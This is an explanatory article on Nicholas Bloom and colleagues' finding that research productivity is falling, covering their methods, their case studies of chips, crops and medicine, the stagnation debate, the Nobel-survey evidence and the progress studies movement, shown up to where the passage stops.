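# Nicholas Bloom's research productivity finding in the debates over stagnation, progress studies and AI

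## How Bloom and his co-authors measured research productivity

Nicholas Bloom, an economist at Stanford University, worked with Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb to measure how much growth a given amount of research yields. Their working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues 2017), reported that American research effort has grown enormously while the economy's growth rate has not risen, so each unit of effort yields far less than it used to. The result became central evidence in the debate over whether science and technology are slowing down. The economist Tyler Cowen had already argued in that debate that rich countries have been in a "great stagnation" since about the early 1970s. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) published a revised version under the same title in the *American Economic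 Review*, in which some of the numbers differ.

Economists usually gauge technological progress by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a country's labour and capital both grow by 1% and its output grows by 3%, its TFP has grown by about 2%. Economists do not observe TFP directly, so they calculate its growth as the output growth left over after accounting for labour and capital. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that the result depends on how economists estimate factors such as education and capital's share of income.

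Bloom and his co-authors split growth into two parts:

economic growth = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Bloom and his co-authors define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. If growth stays at 2% a year while that number doubles, research productivity has by definition halved. The difficulty is in finding good numbers for growth and research effort, and in making sure that the research they count is the research that produced the growth.

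Ideas have no natural unit, so Bloom and his co-authors follow a convention of growth theory and treat an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage. Suppose a constant staff of plant breeders adds two bushels an acre to the corn harvest every year. That is growth of 2% when the harvest is 100 bushels an acre. At 200 bushels, the same gain is growth of only 1%, so measured research productivity has halved. Bloom and his co-authors acknowledge this, writing that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

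### The assumption they set out to test

An idea production function is an equation for how much new technology a given research effort produces. In the best-known growth models of the early 1990s, by Paul Romer and by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, it is very simple:

growth rate of A = α × S

Here A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers and α is research productivity, which is constant. A fixed number of researchers can then keep an economy growing at a steady rate for ever, and a permanent research subsidy permanently raises the growth rate. According to Bloom and colleagues, the great majority of papers on economic growth in the decade before theirs still used such models, partly for convenience.

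Jones had doubted the assumption for more than twenty years. In *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) argued that the history of the industrialised countries contradicts it. More researchers should have meant faster growth, but growth had not sped up as their number rose. Jones proposed a modified version of Romer's model in which growth still comes from research and development (R&D), but its long-run rate depends only on quantities that economists usually take as given, such as population growth.

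Other economists, including Young (1998) in *Growth without Scale Effects*, responded with models in which research productivity could be constant for each product. A bigger economy makes more kinds of product, and each kind needs its own researchers. If the number of researchers and the number of products both double, each product still has the same number of researchers and improves at the same pace. Research productivity would then appear to fall in the national totals even though it hadn't fallen for any product. To answer this, Bloom and his co-authors had to look at single products, which was their paper's main addition to Jones's earlier argument from the totals.

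### Why they divide spending by a wage

Most data on research record spending, so Bloom and his co-authors convert spending into an effective number of researchers by dividing it by the average income of men with at least four years of college. They then divide growth by this number rather than by dollars, because researchers' pay rises as an economy grows richer. A laboratory that spends $10 million when a researcher costs $100,000 can hire 100 people. If it spends $20 million when a researcher costs $200,000, it can still hire only 100, although its spending has doubled.

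The division also follows from the theory. If research spending R produces new technology at the rate αR, the level of technology A grows at the rate αR/A, which equals (αw/A) × (R/w), where w is the wage. Here R/w is the effective number of researchers and αw/A is research productivity. Because wages in these models rise in step with technology, w/A stays constant, and so should research productivity. In slides from March 2018, also titled *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2018) warn that using undeflated spending would show a decline in research productivity even in an economy where the old assumption was true.

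Erdil and colleagues cite an argument by Ekerdt and Wu that the last researcher a growing field hires may be less productive than the average one. If so, dividing research spending by the wage overstates how much research the extra money bought.

### Moore's law

The authors' favourite case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That is growth of about 35% a year, a pace chip density kept from 1971 to 2014. To measure the research input, the authors added up the R&D spending of Intel, Fairchild, Texas Instruments, Motorola and more than 25 other firms. They estimated how much of each firm's research went into chips from the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors. They took particular care over the 1970s, because leaving out an early firm would have made the later rise in research look too steep.

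Effective research rose 18-fold over the period while growth stayed constant. If research effort in 1971 is set at 1, research productivity falls from 35/1 to 35/18. This is an 18-fold drop, or 6.8% a year, a rate at which productivity halves about every ten years. The figure of 18 is the same in both versions of the paper.

Research productivity in chips clearly fell, but the size of the fall is quite uncertain because it depends on what is counted. Bui (2025), in a set of reading-group slides titled *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, reproduces the published version's alternative estimates. Productivity falls between 8-fold and 26-fold under narrower and broader definitions of chip research, and between 5-fold and 13-fold when the semiconductor industry's TFP replaces chip density.

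Researchers may also duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the ideas they produce. Growth theorists call this "stepping on toes" and allow for it by raising S to a power λ below 1. Bloom and his co-authors set λ at 1, partly because economists do not agree on its value. With λ at 3/4, the 6.8% decline would shrink to about 5.1%, but research effort would still have to double just as often to keep growth constant.

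### The whole economy, crops, medicine and firms

The table gives a selection of the results. The 2020 figures are those of the published version, by way of Bui.

| Case | Research effort | Research productivity | Change per year | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, since the 1930s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold | −5.1% | 2017 |
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold | −6.8% | 2020 |
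| Corn, seed research only, 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | −9.9% | 2020 |
| Cotton, with crop protection, 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up about 1.7-fold | +1.3% | 2020 |
| All cancers, by publications, 1975–2006 | up 3.5-fold | down 1.2-fold | −0.6% | 2020 |
| Heart disease, by clinical trials, 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold | −7.2% | 2020 |
| Listed firms, by sales, three decades | up 3.8-fold | down 9.2-fold | −11.1% | 2020 |

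For the economy as a whole, the output is TFP growth decade by decade. The input is investment in intellectual property products, a national accounts category that is mostly R&D but also includes software, music, books and films. Bloom and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 in the 41-fold fall in research productivity to growth in research effort, and a factor of less than 2 to slower TFP growth. Between the 1980s and the 2000s, rising effort accounts for the entire fall. Research productivity would therefore still have fallen, though somewhat less, if TFP growth had not slowed at all. In both versions, the authors conclude that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

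The statistics no doubt miss some real growth, but an error of constant size would not reconcile the data with the old assumption that research productivity is constant. Research inputs grow by 5% to 7% a year or more in the cases Bloom and his co-authors study, so they double every 10 to 15 years. For the assumption to hold, true growth rates would have to double just as often, and there is no sign of anything like that.

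For agriculture, Bloom and his co-authors measured yields per acre of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat. They chose yields over output per farmer because yields depend more directly on seed research, while output per farmer depends heavily on tractors. They counted research in two ways, once for seeds alone and once with research on pesticides and other crop protection added. Research productivity falls on seven of the eight resulting measures. The exception is cotton with crop protection included, where research effort rose little in forty years and yield growth rose more. The size of the fall depends greatly on which research is counted. In corn, research productivity falls 52-fold when only seed research is counted and 12-fold when crop protection is added. The agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, dispute the measure itself.

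The evidence from medicine is the most mixed. Life expectancy rises by a roughly steady number of years per decade, so Bloom and his co-authors didn't measure progress in percentages here. They calculated the years of life that falling death rates from a disease save per 1,000 people, and divided that by the number of scientific publications on the disease, or by the number that report clinical trials. By this measure, a steady absolute gain, such as the same number of extra bushels an acre each year, keeps research productivity constant if the amount of research doesn't grow. Research productivity for heart disease still fell by 3.7% a year measured by all publications and by 7.2% measured by clinical trials, and it fell faster for breast cancer.

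For all cancers together, the estimated decline in research productivity depends heavily on how research effort is measured. It is only 0.6% a year when effort is measured by all publications, but 5.1% when it is measured by clinical trials (5.7% in the 2017 summary table). Research productivity for cancer rose substantially from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell, which Bloom and colleagues take as a hint that ideas in some fields may get easier to find before they get harder. They also compared the number of new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration with the pharmaceutical industry's R&D, and found that research productivity fell 3.5% a year between 1970 and 2015, though this simple count treats minor and major drugs alike. NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*, a summary of the working paper, reports that the decline in drug research productivity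 has slowed since 2007.

The case studies were not a random sample, so they may not be typical. Bloom and his co-authors also considered the price of light, solar panels, genome sequencing and the speed of air travel, but gave them up because they could not tell which research to count. They then turned to listed American companies that report R&D, and used growth in sales, employment or stock market value as a proxy for ideas. This evidence is looser because a firm's sales can rise for many reasons besides invention. The main sample also leaves out any decade in which a firm shrank. When the authors relaxed that rule in the 2017 version, the number of firms they could follow over three decades rose from 469 to 986, and the measured fall in research productivity shrank from 9.2-fold to between 6- and 8-fold. Research productivity was roughly constant in fewer than one firm in twenty, though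 it rose in about one in eight.

The published version adds data from the US Census of Manufacturing, which allow a check on the wage method. Research productivity in manufacturing firms falls by 7.8% a year when the input is spending divided by the wage, and by 6.0% when it is the number of scientists. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* applies the same general approach to German firms and reports a decline of 5.2% a year.

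### How much harder each step gets

If research productivity falls nearly everywhere, why did growth not collapse? The authors turn to semi-endogenous growth theory, the family of models that descends from Jones's 1995 paper, in which steady growth needs research effort that keeps growing. Its idea production function adds one term to the old one:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

Research productivity is now α × A^(−β), which falls as technology, A, advances. The exponent β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Each doubling of A multiplies the number of researchers needed to sustain the same growth rate by 2^β. If β is zero, research productivity is constant, as in Romer's model.

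For growth to stay constant, S must rise exactly fast enough to offset the shrinking term, which means that S must grow β times as fast as A. Turned round, this gives the theory's main result:

long-run growth rate = growth rate of research effort / β

A one-off increase in the number of researchers, even a permanent one, therefore speeds up growth only temporarily. The economy ends up richer than it would have been but growing at its old rate. This is a level effect rather than a growth effect, a distinction Jones (1998) draws among idea-based models in *Growth*. Bloom and his co-authors call the predicament a "Red Queen" result, after the Lewis Carroll character who must run to stay in the same place. If research effort grows more slowly, the economy eventually does too, and in 2017 they thought this might have contributed to the productivity slowdown of the previous fifteen years.

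The equation also explains why firms invest heavily in chip research even though research productivity there falls by about 7% a year, faster than in the economy as a whole. Research productivity falls at β times the growth rate of A, so β is the rate of decline divided by the growth rate. For chips, where A grows by about 35% a year, β is 7/35, or 0.2. For the whole economy, where research productivity falls by about 5% a year and TFP grows by only about 1.5%, β is more than 3. The 2017 version of the paper gives 3.4. Erdil and colleagues take a value of about 0.32 for λ/β from the 2020 version, which makes the published β about 3.1 if λ is 1.

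The estimate of 0.2 for semiconductors means that each doubling of chip density raised the research needed for the next one by about 15%, while the estimate of 3.1 for the whole economy means that a doubling of TFP would raise the research needed to maintain the same growth rate more than eightfold. Chip density doubled about 21 times in 43 years, and 21 increases of 15% produce roughly the 18-fold rise that Bloom and his co-authors measured. Research productivity in semiconductors fell fast because the industry advanced so fast, and the industry could afford the extra research because demand for better chips was so widespread.

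These values of β are less precise than their decimals suggest. Erdil and colleagues class the method, which divides one average growth rate by another, as "naive" and suitable for rough estimates. They also report that when they fit the equation to data statistically, often no measure of research input predicts progress significantly better than leaving research out. The equation may still be right, but the long parallel trends behind β are weak evidence for this particular form of it.

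### What the authors thought might be wrong

Research productivity could fall within every product line without falling overall if growth came mainly from new lines, as when electricity followed steam and semiconductors followed both. Bloom and his co-authors respond first with the aggregate figures, which show research productivity falling 41-fold even in the extreme case where all growth comes from new lines. The objection could still hold if the whole increase in research went into improving existing products while a constant number of people kept inventing new ones at a constant rate. They call this conceptually possible but unlikely, since it is hard to see why a growing population would send no additional researchers to the one activity where research had not become less productive.

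The decline in research productivity may have other causes. Established firms may have shifted towards "defensive" R&D to protect their market position. Public funding of research has shrunk as a share of the economy, and applied research may have become less productive because it has less basic research to draw on. The authors' 2018 slides also list rising regulation and a shift in research aims from chip speed or yield per acre to qualities that the output measures don't capture. Because research productivity is a ratio of growth to effort, any of these would lower it even if ideas were no harder to find than before.

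## How the finding entered the debate over slowing science

Cowen had made slow growth a popular subject with *The Great Stagnation* (2011), six years before Bloom and his co-authors circulated their working paper. He compared three sources of America's earlier growth to low-hanging fruit, which is easy to pick but runs out. They were free land, the great technologies of the industrial age, and clever children who had never had much schooling. A country can bring secondary school and college to most of its bright children only once. Cowen pointed to American median family income, which rose fast after the Second World War but has grown slowly since about 1973.

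Productivity growth slowed at about the same time. *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* (2019), a survey by Cowen and the policy analyst Ben Southwood, quotes figures for American total factor productivity. It grew by well over 2% a year from 1919 to 1948, about 2% from 1948 to 1973, and only about 0.5% from 1973 to 1995. Growth was 2% or more at times between the mid-1990s and the early 2000s, then averaged well below 1% in the years after the financial crisis.

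A common objection is that these statistics miss the value of free digital services. Cowen and Southwood reply that the missing value is too small to explain the slowdown. Erik Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh put it at about $106 billion a year, well under 1% of American output. Chad Syverson estimated that the slowdown since 2004 had cost the United States $2.7 trillion in lost output, and found that countries with much smaller technology industries had slowed by similar amounts. The objection also doesn't account for the first drop in productivity growth, which came in 1973, long before the internet was in general use.

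Cowen expected the stagnation to end. He thought new technologies could restart fast growth, and he wrote in his subtitle that America would eventually "feel better". Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, was more pessimistic. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) he argued that electricity, cars, clean water, antibiotics and the other innovations of industrialisation changed life more than any later wave will.

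Bloom and his co-authors cite both Cowen's and Gordon's books. Those books had mainly documented the slowdown in growth, and Bloom and his co-authors also measured the research that went into producing growth. They found that chip research had become less productive even while chips improved at a steady pace, so the case for diminishing returns no longer depended on growth having slowed. But the finding doesn't settle the disagreement between Cowen and Gordon, because a past fall in research productivity is compatible with either of their forecasts.

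### The 2018 meeting

In 2018, Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about how science works, organised a conference around the paper. The blogger Scott Alexander described the conference on Slate Star Codex. Michael Webb answered questions about the paper there, and many people asked why it compares percentage growth in transistors with the absolute number of researchers. Webb replied that a new material that makes transistors 5% smaller gives the same percentage gain whether a chip holds a hundred of them or a million.

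In Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 1*, the science writer John Horgan also reported on a two-day meeting in March 2018 that the Bloom paper had partly inspired. About 20 people attended. Horgan and Alexander were very probably at the same event, because the subject and season match, though Horgan does not name the organisers and Alexander gives only a rough date.

The people Horgan met disagreed about whether science had slowed. Biologists insisted that discovery was speeding up, citing the gene-editing method CRISPR and optogenetics, which uses light to control nerve cells. When the organisers asked for a vote of yes, no or other, Horgan chose "other", reasoning that some fields, such as psychiatry, were arguably going backwards.

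Those who accepted the slowdown disagreed about its cause. Some thought scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Alexander, who agreed, compares the discoveries of two chemical elements. A 17th-century experimenter found phosphorus in his own urine, while element 117 required an accelerator in Tennessee, a nuclear reactor and a second accelerator in Russia, and an international team. Others blamed institutions, citing badly paid doctoral students, very long postdoctoral posts and endless grant applications. Still others thought that a few outstanding scientists make nearly all the progress and would be in the field anyway, so expanding it adds competent people who contribute little. Horgan heard an expert on unreliable research findings argue that fiercer competition for publications, grants and tenure had made science less trustworthy.

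Another explanation prominent in the wider debate is the growing "burden of knowledge", which Benjamin Jones, a different economist from Bloom's co-author Charles Jones, proposed in a 2009 paper. He argued that researchers must learn what is already known in a field before they can add to it, and that each generation leaves more to learn. Researchers therefore train for longer and specialise more narrowly, so they need larger teams to combine knowledge that one person used to have. Bloom and his co-authors also cite this paper. Cowen and Southwood list several trends that fit the explanation: American innovators are older when they make their first innovation, doctorates take longer, and each inventor takes out fewer patents. If Jones is right, research productivity can fall even when there are as many good ideas left to find as ever, because researchers need more training and larger teams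 to reach them.

The best policy depends heavily on which explanation is right. Better grant rules could give scientists back time they now spend on grant applications, but they can't increase the number of easy discoveries left to make. At the end of the conference, the moderator asked who thought a concerted effort could fix the problem, and Alexander reports that almost everyone raised a hand.

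### Collison and Nielsen's survey of Nobel discoveries

Collison and Nielsen published their own argument, "Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck", in *The Atlantic* in November 2018. To find out whether scientific discoveries had become more or less important over time, they asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel Prize-winning discoveries in their own fields. A physicist might be asked whether the discovery of the neutron contributed more to scientific understanding than the discovery of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Science is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, 93 physicists from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs, or about 15 each.

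Collison and Nielsen assigned each discovery to the decade in which scientists made it, not the decade of the prize. They then calculated how likely a discovery from one decade was to beat one from another. Physics scores poorly in the first decade of the 20th century, when the Nobel committee was still working out what the prize was for. One early award was for a better way of lighting lighthouses and buoys. Scores are highest from the 1910s through the 1930s, the years of quantum mechanics, and then decline, apart from a recovery in the 1960s.

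Chemistry and medicine look different. Horgan, in Scientific American's *Facing the End of Science*, describes their scores as more or less flat. The economist Matt Clancy reads the same results a little more favourably in *Science is getting harder*, noting that discoveries from the second half of the century did better than those from the first half, with no clear trend after 1950.

The survey stops at the end of the 1980s because only three physics discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize by 2018, too few to give a reliable score. Collison and Nielsen thought the shortage was a bad sign, since the committee was choosing discoveries from the 1970s and 1980s over recent work, and those decades had not scored well either.

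Collison and Nielsen compared these results with the growth in research. The number of scientists, the number of publications and spending on science had all risen enormously, and research teams had nearly quadrupled in size over the 20th century. Ernest Rutherford was the sole author of his 1911 paper on the atomic nucleus, while the two 2012 papers announcing the Higgs particle had about a thousand authors each. Collison and Nielsen concluded that science was producing its most important breakthroughs at a nearly constant rate, but that each one took far more people and money.

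Collison and Nielsen did not conclude that science was nearly finished. In passages that appear in New Savanna's *Innovation, stagnation, and construction* (2018), they contrast two pictures of science. If it is like mapping a continent, discoveries must get harder as the map fills in. But new questions can arise at each level of complexity. For example, the equations for a single water molecule would not lead anyone to expect rainbows or breaking waves. Collison and Nielsen hoped new fields of this kind could speed science up again, and thought it had perhaps stayed too long in established ones. They wanted universities, grant agencies and governments to treat the problem as a major subject. In the passage reposted as Lifeboat Foundation's *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, they write that the evidence "demands a large-scale institutional response". They also suggest that scientists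 have been slow to respond partly because most of them want more research funding, and talk of diminishing returns might endanger it. Horgan shared their hope for new fields but doubted that reforming institutions would help.

### What the survey can and cannot measure

Collison and Nielsen's argument has the same structure as the Bloom paper's, with output roughly steady and inputs rising steeply, but they measured output by how important scientists think a discovery is, whereas Bloom and his co-authors measured growth. A finding can matter a great deal by one standard and hardly at all by the other. Horgan remarks that the Big Bang theory does nothing for gross national product. Better seed, on the other hand, can raise harvests for decades without changing anyone's understanding of nature.

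The survey also yields only a ranking. It can show that physicists prefer discoveries from the 1920s to those of the 1980s, but not whether the older ones were 10% more important or ten times as important. Nobody can divide a ranking by research spending to get a figure like the 18-fold fall for chips, so the essay's claim that science has become much less efficient is a reasonable inference but not a measurement.

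Another objection is that the survey relies on Nobel Prizes, and the committees make about one award per field each year however much good work there is. If the number of discoveries worthy of the physics prize had risen tenfold, nine in ten would be missing from the survey. Clancy has a good answer. The best of a hundred candidates should usually be better than the best of ten, so a much larger scientific workforce should have made the winners more impressive. Papers and scientists multiplied between 1950 and 1980, yet the winning discoveries in chemistry and medicine did not score higher.

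That answer assumes that the committees can still find the best work, which Yves Gingras and Matthew Wallace doubt, according to Physics World's *Do citations take the shine off the Nobel prize?*. They found that prizewinners between 1971 and 2007 no longer stood out in citation rankings as earlier winners had. They attribute this to science having split into so many specialities that it is hard to identify an obvious winner for a whole discipline. The prizes also leave out much of science, and Lab Manager's *Nobel Prize-Winning Work Is Concentrated in Minority of Scientific Fields* lists ophthalmology, emergency medicine and environmental engineering among the fields without any. In *The "Missing Nobels"*, Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule (2026) screened about 2,700 international science prizes and concluded that the structure of recognition has not kept pace with modern discovery.

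Scientists may also judge old work to be more important because they have had longer to build on it. This bias can't explain all the results, since chemists and medical researchers preferred work from the later half of the century. It could still exaggerate the decline in physics, where students learn the discoveries of the 1920s as the foundation of the subject.

Science prizes now go to older work than they once did, and there are two possible explanations. According to Clancy, about 90% of the papers behind each year's prizes were less than twenty years old until the 1970s, but by 2015 the share was close to 50%. Recent work may be less impressive, or the committees may be working through a backlog while the discoverers are still alive. Clancy leans towards the first explanation because committees can still move fast when they want to, as they did in 2020, when Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle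 Charpentier won for work on CRISPR that was less than a decade old.

### Clancy's other indicators

Clancy starts from the Bloom paper's finding about technology and asks whether the same is true of science. He says that science is getting harder, meaning that a discovery of a given size takes more effort than it used to, but he does not claim that it is ending. He collects several measures because any single one could mislead.

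| Indicator | What happened | A possible complication |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per author | Steady at about 2 for a century, with a recent rise | Authors may be publishing smaller findings |
| A new paper's chance of ever joining the 0.1% most cited in its field | Lower in fields that publish more papers | Large fields may keep citing a fixed canon |
| Distinct topics per 10,000 topics in paper titles | Growth slowed after the 1970s, then turned slightly negative | Title phrases are a rough guide to subject matter |
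| Share of scientific citations that go to recent papers | Down since about 1955 | Papers cite more old work, and scientists are older |
| Citations to papers under five years old, per patent that cites research | Down from about 4 around 2000 to under 3.5 by 2015 | Patents draw on only part of science |

The first indicator, the number of papers published, has held steady, but it is weak evidence of the size of the discoveries in them because journals decide what counts as publishable. The share of citations going to recent work has fallen, which is less worrying because scientists cite about as much new research as before and have added many references to older research. The patent figures are harder to dismiss, because inventors have little reason to please senior academics and the number of recent papers they cite has fallen, not just the share.

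Together, the indicators are stronger evidence than the Nobel survey alone. But none of them measures research productivity as the Bloom paper defines it, and most depend on whom researchers choose to cite.

### Progress per person and progress in total

Cowen and Southwood's 2019 survey gives the most balanced account from this circle. They call the Bloom paper perhaps the strongest single piece of evidence that scientific progress is slowing, and they accept its main conclusion but think it overstates the problem. They ask why researchers' wages have not fallen if researchers have become so much less productive.

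Cowen and Southwood suggest several reasons why the measured decline in research productivity could be too steep. Many people who count as researchers spend much of their time on teaching and administration. Firms may need more scientists than before to adapt a published idea to their own products. Businesses may have become less productive for reasons unrelated to research, and hired more researchers in response. Finally, the best returns may be in new fields, such as how to run a social network. Bloom and his co-authors considered a similar objection about new product lines. Like them, Cowen and Southwood answer it with figures for the whole economy, where growth has slowed.

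Their main contribution is to distinguish progress per person from total progress. Most per-person measures have slowed, including income growth in rich countries and the number of notable innovators relative to population, but most totals have not. World output was growing by 3% to 4% a year, probably faster than at any time before the 20th century, and new technologies reach poor countries much sooner than they used to. Cotton spindles, invented in 1779, took an average of 130 years to spread across countries, while the internet took 6. A list of 1,510 great scientists compiled by the writer Isaac Asimov shows a rising total but a recent decline relative to population.

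Whether progress has slowed depends partly on whether a person cares about total progress or progress per researcher. Someone who wants a cure for a disease cares about the total, because one cure serves everybody no matter how many researchers it took, while someone who pays for research cares about progress per researcher. Bloom's finding is about progress per researcher, so it can hold even while the total rises.

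The totals also need some caution, because much of the growth in world output came from China, India and other countries adopting technology that already existed. Cowen and Southwood argue that working out how to adopt it was itself a kind of knowledge, since no Western adviser had planned China's path and no other country has copied it with the same success. They may be right, but this is a much broader idea of science than the one in the Bloom paper or the Nobel survey.

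### From the finding to a movement

On 30 July 2019, a few days before the date on Cowen and Southwood's paper, Collison and Cowen published "We Need a New Science of Progress" in *The Atlantic*. On his website, Collison describes the article as in some ways a sequel to his essay with Nielsen. In that essay, he and Nielsen had called for scientific institutions to respond. Collison and Cowen now proposed a field called "progress studies" to work out what the response should be.

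Collison and Cowen's subject was also much wider than that of the Bloom paper or the Nobel essay. By progress they meant the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advances that have raised living standards over the past two centuries, according to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *We need a new science of progress* (2019). They complained that research on these questions was scattered. Somebody who wants to know how to find and train talented students has to consult psychologists, sociologists, anthropologists, historians and economists, who often don't read the same journals or attend the same conferences. They also wrote that "mere comprehension is not the goal", in a passage quoted in New Savanna's *A call for progress studies* (2019). In their article they asked why Silicon Valley arose in California rather than Japan or Boston, and whether people can deliberately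 create such conditions.

Collison and Cowen's article annoyed many academics. In a commentary for Project Syndicate, the economist Diane Coyle (2019) reported "righteous indignation" from scholars who pointed to the large amount of existing research on the same questions. Cowen replied on his blog that the article discusses its predecessors in at least nine paragraphs. The critics were right that economists had studied growth and innovation for decades, and the Bloom paper is an example. But Collison and Cowen were asking for a field organised around practical recommendations, as medicine is.

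The movement grew mainly through magazines, think tanks and fellowships rather than through a large new university discipline. Southwood and three others started the online magazine *Works in Progress* in 2020, and Stripe Press, the publishing arm of Collison's company, took it over in 2022. Jason Crawford turned his blog *The Roots of Progress* into a non-profit in 2021. It is now an institute that awards fellowships to writers, and it held its second annual conference in Berkeley in October 2025.

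The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney founded in 2021, works most directly on the problem that Collison and Nielsen raised. It partners with the National Science Foundation, one of the main American funders of basic research, to find ways of awarding grants that do more for scientific progress. The work applies metascience, the study of how science is done and funded. If poor institutions explain much of the decline in research productivity, such work could reverse some of it.

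Writers in the progress studies movement have relied heavily on the paper by Bloom and his co-authors. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022) repeats the paper's 18-fold figure for chips but disputes the usual conclusion that ideas have become harder to find. It argues that scientists may instead have become less well equipped to find them. The possible reasons it gives include the decline of industrial laboratories and a grant system that, by some estimates, takes up nearly half of scientists' time.

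## Does the finding show that ideas are running out?

Few critics deny that research effort has risen much faster than growth. Clancy, who reviewed the evidence for the OECD, found considerable agreement that steady percentage progress in a technology usually takes more and more research. He adds that none of the studies he reviewed counts ideas themselves, and that it is unclear how anyone could. Most of the argument is therefore about how to interpret the numbers.

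### Why expect constant percentage growth?

Soon after the working paper appeared, the economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*, accepted that progress gets harder by the paper's test, which is whether a fixed number of researchers can keep up the same percentage growth, but he asked why that should be the test. He also found it unsurprising that inventions add less to the well-being of people who are already much richer. He ended the short note by saying he had to think about the question more.

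Scott Alexander developed the same doubt at length. He thinks people should have expected steady progress from a fast-growing number of researchers, and he works out what would have happened if progress had sped up in proportion to their number. The American economy grew by about 2% a year in 1930, and the number of researchers has since risen roughly 25-fold. If growth had risen as much, it would now be 50% a year, and someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned about $50 million in 2018. Life expectancy at 65 was rising by about two years a decade in 1930. If that rate had kept pace with the number of medical researchers, it would have reached ten years a decade by about 1955, and old people would have gained a year of remaining life for every year they lived.

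Alexander finds the same pattern outside modern science. By his rough estimate, ancient Greece had a thousandth as many scientists as the modern West, yet Greeks worked out the size of the Earth and learned to predict eclipses. Shakespeare's England had about 1% of the population of today's English-speaking countries, but those countries do not seem to have a hundred writers as good as Shakespeare. There were two local marathons in 1900 and more than 800 now, but records have not fallen any faster. He concludes that people make the easy discoveries first. In his view, badly run universities can't be the main cause, because they would have to have been getting worse since ancient Athens.

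Some of these examples are weak, because the human body limits marathon times and nobody knows how to count writers of Shakespeare's calibre. The economic example is much stronger and is essentially Jones's 1995 argument against Romer's model. Alexander and the Bloom team therefore agree that constant research does not produce constant percentage growth, but they disagree about whether this is surprising.

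Webb and Romer had both given reasons to take the assumption seriously. Webb said at the 2018 meeting that a discovery tends to improve a technology by a percentage. Romer argued that an engineer today should be more productive than one a century ago, because today's engineer can draw on a hundred years of solved problems.

The assumption is also less extreme than it sounds, because spending on equipment can grow while the "effective number of researchers" stays constant. In an example from Clancy, salaries and research spending both quadruple, so the effective number doesn't change. If half the money always goes to salaries, the industry employs as many scientists as before but has four times as much to spend on everything else.

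Percentage growth is a more natural measure for some technologies than for others. In Clancy's simplified account of American corn, research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008 while yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre every year, so growth slowed from 1.5% to 1.0% a year. Research productivity fell by a third if measured by percentage growth, but didn't fall if measured in bushels. Absolute gains make far less sense for chips. Between 1971 and 2014, density doubled about 21 times while research rose 18-fold, so by that measure each researcher in 2014 would be more than 100,000 times as productive as one in 1971. Bloom and his co-authors wanted to know whether an economy can keep growing at a steady rate, and percentages are the right measure for that question. But a fall in research productivity on that measure doesn't mean that researchers achieve less in absolute terms.

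### Harder ideas and slower growth

Jason Crawford (2022), in *Draft for comment*, argues that many readers outside economics have drawn the wrong conclusion from the paper. Ideas get harder to find, he writes, but that alone doesn't slow growth. The growth rate also depends on how fast research effort rises, as Moore's law shows. Jones himself uses the theory to explain why American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years.

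Crawford also has a good historical argument. If the growing difficulty of finding ideas fully explained the growth rate, growth should have been fastest in prehistory, when the easiest ideas were still available. Instead it sped up over thousands of years, held steady for about 150 years and slowed in the last 50. Economists therefore need to explain the slowdown by something that changed in the middle of the 20th century. Crawford suspects scientific, corporate and legal institutions, which the models leave out. Some causes may have nothing to do with research. Clancy cites the economist Dietrich Vollrath, who attributes part of the slowdown in TFP since 2000 to people spending more on services and moving around the country less.

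Crawford still concedes a lot, because his argument makes steady growth depend on research effort that never stops growing. If effort levelled off, the Bloom team's model implies that technology would keep advancing, but ever more slowly. With TFP growing by 1.5% a year and β at about 3.1, the growth rate would halve in roughly 22 years and fall to a quarter of its initial level in about 65. The exact figures are unreliable because β is so uncertain, but the slowdown would be gradual.

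A country can raise its research effort for a long time by moving a larger share of its workers into research, but its population eventually sets a limit. World population growth has been slowing for more than fifty years. Crawford doesn't think this explains the stagnation so far, because the number of researchers has kept rising, but he sees it as a long-term concern. He hopes that better tools, from spreadsheets to space telescopes, will also help people find ideas.

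He also argues that an invention raises TFP only once people have built it and adopted it widely, so an obstacle anywhere between the laboratory and the customer would look like a fall in research productivity.

### From research to patents, and from patents to growth

Teresa Fort, an economist at Dartmouth College, and four co-authors looked for that obstacle in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026). Bloom and his co-authors had compared research directly with growth. Fort and her co-authors used patents as a count of ideas, so they could test separately whether research still leads to patents and whether patents are still associated with growth.

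They linked American patents to Census Bureau records of private employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021. Their patent counts stop with applications from 2016, to allow time for the patent office to decide on them. They first found the same puzzle in their own data. Growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat while research spending, after inflation, roughly tripled.

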